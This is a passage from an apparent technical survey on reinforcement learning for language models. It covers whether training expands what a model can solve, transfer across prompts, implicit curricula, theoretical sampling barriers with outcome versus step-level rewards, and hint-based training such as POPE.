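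The clearest net gain from reinforcement learning is in a larger model, the 27B model in *AuXSpec* (2026), which writes formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 of 300 problems that the fine-tuned model it started from did not, while the starting model solved only 1 that the trained model missed. The trained model solved more problems with 8 attempts than the starting model did with 256. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

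*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a similar change in a model trained to do office work with software tools. Its pass@32 rose from 90.7 to 98.1 percent, but 32 attempts are weak evidence of what it could do with thousands. In factual recall, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the advantage of trained models consistently shrank as the number of samples approached 256, which suggests that training mostly made known facts easier to retrieve.

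Wu and colleagues measured smaller net losses in their 14B models than in their 1.5B ones, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The training recipes differ, and the larger models had fewer attempts and less room to improve because they already solved nearly all the mathematics questions. The task seems to matter at least as much as size. Net losses are common on competition mathematics, for which many starting models have been heavily prepared, while the largest gains are in planning puzzles and program specifications.

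None of these studies covers a leading model of late 2026, and several of the training runs lasted only 100 to 300 steps. The results from models of 1B to 14B parameters show that coverage can fall even as single-attempt accuracy rises, but we can't infer from them whether much longer training on more varied tasks would reduce or increase coverage overall.

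## Whether learning from other prompts can fill the gap

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on prompts it can already solve may raise the probability of correct responses to a prompt it has never solved. This is the most serious objection to the argument about missing samples, which treats each prompt separately, because such transfer doesn't require even one success on the unsolved prompt.

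Suppose the model can solve two geometry problems, A and B, only by reflecting part of the figure. It tries this 2 percent of the time. When it does, it solves A half the time and B one time in twenty, so p is 0.01 for A and 0.001 for B, as in the running example. About ten of 1,000 responses to A are correct, but 1,000 responses to B often include no correct ones.

Training on A's successes then raises the model's chance of trying a reflection on A to 90 percent. The effect on B depends on how far the model treats the two problems alike:

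| What carries over to B | Chance of trying a reflection | p for B | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| Half the change in log-odds | 30% | 0.015 | 199 |
| The whole change | 90% | 0.045 | 66 |
| A harmful habit | 0.2% | 0.0001 | 29,956 |

The last row assumes that a coordinate calculation also solves A. Training on A may then favour the calculation and make reflections ten times rarer, but the calculation fails on B.

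In the middle two rows, the model becomes much better at B without seeing a correct response to it. A's successes provide information about B that B's own samples lack, and the network can produce responses it hasn't stored.

### Success after a long plateau

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on puzzles the model had almost certainly never seen. The puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new families of puzzles. In the family called HAS, a program must accept the tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

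Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts each. For 100 test problems, this gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.023 percent on the average p. Sun and colleagues then trained the model by GRPO on 742 other HAS problems, with 48 problems per step and 16 responses to each. They tried three rewards:

- A reward only for programs that passed every test produced no progress.
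- A reward equal to the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01 percent of programs passing every test.
- Starting with the partial reward and then switching to the all-or-nothing one left the success rate below 1 percent for about 450 more steps. It then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent, and the model could solve the test problems too.

Because the reward gives partial credit, GRPO can learn from a group of programs that all fail, as long as they pass different numbers of tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GRPO can learn from an all-or-nothing reward when no sampled program succeeds.

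The plateau probably contained some successes as well. If 0.01 percent of programs were correct throughout, the 345,600 responses drawn in 450 steps would include about 35 correct ones. Each problem would get about 466 responses and have a 95 percent chance of no success. If training had to learn each problem separately, it could learn only about one in twenty. But a single strategy solves the whole family, so a few dozen successes spread over different problems may be enough to teach it.

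A second experiment used easier puzzles in place of partial credit. The model trained on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. Like HAS, the intermediate family REGEX involves finding patterns in the tape, and after training on it the model mastered HAS almost completely. The other intermediate family, COMPR, treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers, and after training on it the model's success rate on HAS stayed low. The two families are about equally difficult, so the difference probably comes from how closely they resemble HAS, although the experiment compared only this one pair. On a harder family, PREPEND, even partial credit never led to a fully correct program.

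Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with an all-or-nothing reward. The model had practised features such as gravity and moving containers only separately, but it solved 60 to 70 percent of the problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still failed nearly all problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those with perfectly periodic paths.

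First successes in ordinary mathematics are harder to distinguish from luck. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 problems and drew 64 responses to each at successive checkpoints. In one run, 120 problems went from no correct responses to at least one, but 116 went from at least one to none, which is about what noise alone would produce. On a separate set of hard problems that the model hadn't trained on, an average of 12 of the 134 unsolved problems gained a first success, while an average of 5.3 previously solved problems went back to having none. This net gain suggests some transfer, though a small one.

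### When easier prompts lead to harder ones

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain how a mixture of easy and hard problems can produce both steady progress and long plateaus. In their theory, a problem consists of L operations applied in order. A small transformer can already carry out each operation but must learn to find the right one at each step. It receives a reward only if the final result is correct.

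Let Δ be the probability of the right next result minus the probability of an unrelated one. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate is about Δ^L, and the training signal is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ).

At Δ = 0.5, this is 0.016 for five operations and 1.4 × 10^-14 for 45. An untrained model therefore learns practically nothing from long problems. It does learn from short ones, which also raises Δ on long problems because the rule for finding the next operation is the same at every length.

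The factor 1 − Δ limits how long this help lasts, because the signal from the short problems fades as the model masters them. If the next problems are only a few times longer, they start to provide a signal before then, and progress continues smoothly. If they are much longer, the signal from the short problems nearly disappears while the longer ones are still too hard. The model then improves very slowly, with almost no reward on the longer problems, until its success rate on them suddenly rises. Huang, Wen and colleagues call this progression an implicit curriculum because nobody schedules the order.

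In a test of this idea on multiplication, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct still got every answer wrong after 1,000 steps of training on five-digit numbers alone. When the training mixture included every length from three to nine digits, each length became learnable soon after the one before it, and the model even solved some nine-digit problems. When the mixture included only three, six and nine digits, training hit a long plateau and nine-digit accuracy stayed at zero. A lack of practice can't explain the failure on nine-digit problems, because they made up a third of the second mixture and only a seventh of the first.

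Contest problems often have little in common, unlike multiplication problems of different lengths, which need the same procedure. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected hard mathematics problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts. They trained the model on 256 of these, with or without 256 easier problems that it solved about 30 percent of the time. Adding the easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model then levelled off, solving fewer hard problems than it did when trained on those alone. Adding problems that the model solved 60 percent of the time was worse still.

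Qu and colleagues then reduced the experiment to one hard problem and one easy one. Adding an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. A related, equally easy problem did much less harm and may have helped slightly, but the paper's text and a figure caption conflict on whether adding it beat training on the hard problem alone.

They attribute the slowdown to interference, in which training keeps improving whatever already earns reward. The weights in the update make this likely. *Don't Let Gains FADE* shows that subtracting the average reward gives a prompt with success rate p an expected weight of p(1 − p), leaving aside the direction of its gradient. A problem with p = 0.3 then has 210 times the weight of one with p = 0.001. If the two need different changes to the model, the update will usually favor the easier one.

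### Which chains of steps outcome rewards can teach

A correct final answer doesn't show which of the steps before it were right. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies when a model can still learn which steps are right. The model in the paper chooses one of several fixed operations at each of H steps and learns only from responses that pass the verifier.

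The quantity that matters is the task-advantage ratio. For a given operation at a given step, it is

P(success | the model chooses this operation) / P(success | it chooses another).

On average, training makes an operation more likely when its ratio is above 1 and less likely when the ratio is below 1. Suppose the right operation's ratio stays above 1 by a fixed margin at every step, and every wrong operation's ratio stays below 1. The number of updates needed to learn the whole chain then grows roughly as H², not exponentially.

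This count leaves out the sampling needed to find successes, because the procedure resamples each prompt until a response passes. Learning can be efficient once successes are available, even when finding the first one is infeasible. Suppose the model initially chooses correctly half the time at each step, and each wrong choice halves the chance of passing. The right operation then has a ratio of 2, and p is 0.75^H. Finding one success takes about 315 responses for 20 steps and about three trillion for 100 steps.

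Learning can also be slow when successes are common. Suppose the prompt is a list of 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset. Multiplying the wrong subset still gives the right answer half the time. But the right choice for any one number improves the odds only if all the other choices are right too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the ratio of the success rate with the right choice to the rate with the wrong one exceeds 1 by about two in a million, and learning takes exponentially long.

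A weak starting model can even learn the wrong method. In another example, the model chooses an operation at each of two steps. Choosing the correct operation both times solves every prompt, choosing the wrong one both times solves half of them, and mixing the two solves none. Let s be the model's initial chance of choosing correctly at each step. A correct first choice leads to success with probability s, and a wrong one with probability (1 − s)/2, so the correct choice is more likely to succeed only if s is above 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that when s is below 1/3, training converges to choosing the wrong operation at both steps, which solves only half the prompts.

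### The base-model barrier

Learning from other prompts has a limit that no algorithm can avoid in the worst case. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove this in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* for linear autoregressive models, which compute each token's score as a weighted sum of fixed features. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, of length H, so p is the probability that the starting model gives that response. They assume that some setting of the weights scores every correct next token above every other token by at least a margin γ.

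Their results depend on the likelihood quantile, roughly the value of p that all but the hardest share ε of prompts exceed. Its exact definition is

Q(ε) = sup{α : P(p ≤ α) ≤ ε},

where P is taken over random prompts. In the earlier set of prompts with p = 0.199 for one half and p = 0.001 for the other, Q(0.1) is 0.001 and Q(0.5) is 0.199.

To bring the average error below ε, a learner may need to check the rewards of at least about

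1/(Q(ε) γ²)

responses, ignoring logarithmic factors. A form of policy gradient nearly achieves this number, apart from an extra term of 1/(ε γ²). The cost is therefore moderate if the starting model gives correct responses a reasonable probability on all but a share ε of prompts. If it does no better than random guessing on a larger share, Q(ε) is k^−H, where k is the number of possible tokens, and the cost grows exponentially with H.

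Better pretraining doesn't remove the barrier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that with too few worked examples to reach an error of ε, any pretraining method can leave Q(ε) as low as k^−H. With somewhat more examples, ordinary pretraining reaches an error of about ε by itself, leaving little for reinforcement learning to improve.

An experiment with a small linear model and 128-token responses illustrates the barrier. The prompts came in 32 types, and on four of them the starting model's p was below 10^-12. After 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples each, training with outcome rewards had improved the model on many of the other types but on none of these four.

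They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. The trained model had a higher likelihood quantile for large ε, but for small ε the estimate was zero for both models. This evidence is weaker because each problem had only 64 responses. A problem with no correct response among 64 could still have a p as high as 4.6 percent.

### Rewards for individual steps

The expected number of draws grows exponentially with the number of steps because the learner must get every step right before receiving any reward. A step-level reward shows after each step whether the response so far is correct. The learner can then keep a correct beginning and redraw only the next step, so the expected numbers of draws for each step add up instead of multiplying.

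For a response of 20 steps with the same chance of success at each, the expected number of draws to find a correct response is:

| Chance of a correct step | p for the whole response | Complete responses, outcome reward only | Single steps, step-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 1,253 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000095 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 10^-20 | 10^20 | 200 |

The last row corresponds to random guessing among ten options. In general, guessing among k options at each of H steps takes k^H complete responses with an outcome reward but only Hk single steps with a step-level reward. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that step-level rewards have the same advantage in learning across prompts. The amount of sampling needed then depends on a token-level likelihood quantile, which replaces p with the lowest probability of any single correct token, given that the earlier tokens are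 correct. In their small experiment, step-level rewards improved performance on the four types of prompt where outcome rewards had failed.

The theorem assumes the step-level reward is always accurate. In the last row of the table, if the checker accepted every correct step but also 1 percent of incorrect ones, about 8 percent of the steps it accepted would be wrong, and only about 18 percent of finished responses would be correct throughout.

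### Why the positive and negative results are compatible

The exponential lower bound applies to the worst problems that satisfy the assumptions, where the solved prompts reveal too little about the unsolved ones. The small experiment was close to this case. Each prompt was a noisy copy of one of 32 mutually perpendicular vectors, so most of what the model learned about one type of prompt had no effect on the others. The types shared only the weights linking consecutive tokens.

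The prompts in the successful experiments had much more in common. One strategy solves every HAS puzzle, and one procedure multiplies numbers of any length. The theory of implicit curricula assumes this similarity, since its model can already perform every operation and uses the same rule to find the next one at all lengths. Huang, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that real problems can also be hard for reasons their theory doesn't cover, such as needing a rare skill.

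The assumption of a single correct response also tends to overstate the barrier, since a real solution usually has many acceptable wordings. Keeping the features fixed is another simplification, because training a real network changes them, which can strengthen or weaken the connection between two prompts.

A prompt's own p and N therefore aren't enough to predict whether training will make it solvable. If the solved prompts teach a method that also works on the unsolved one, the unsolved prompt's miss probability can fall sharply before its first success. Otherwise, it still needs about 1/p samples or information from another source.

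### Demonstrations and hints

A worked solution written by a person or a stronger model can contain steps that the reference policy would almost never produce, so a success that depends on that solution doesn't show that the reference samples were sufficient.

Training directly on human solutions can work badly. Qu and colleagues found that long training made their model memorise the solutions, leaving too little variety for later reinforcement learning. Stopping early left the model unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

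POPE uses human solutions only as hints. For each hard problem, it looks for the shortest opening section of a solution that lets the model succeed at least once. The model then trains by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. It writes everything after the hint and is never trained to imitate the hint.

Suppose that in the running example the model finds the first step once in 200 attempts and completes the solution from there 20 percent of the time, so p is 0.001. If the hint supplies the first step, a group of eight responses contains a success 83 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent without it. If training raises the completion rate to 90 percent, p without the hint rises to 0.0045, even if the model finds the first step no more often. Without the hint, 665 samples are then enough for a 95 percent chance of a success, instead of 2,995, and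 training on those successes can teach the model to find the first step more often.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 10 percent more of the hard training problems when trained with POPE than with standard reinforcement learning, measured by pass@16. On contest benchmarks not used in training, POPE raised the model's single-attempt accuracy from 48 to as much as 58 percent and its pass@16 from 77 to 83 percent.

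Another experiment helps explain how the benefit carries over to problems without hints. Qu and colleagues told the model to continue from the hint without repeating or rephrasing any of it. This instruction improved results with the hint but worsened them without it. Restating the hinted steps seems to help the model connect them to the original problem, so it can later reach similar steps unaided.
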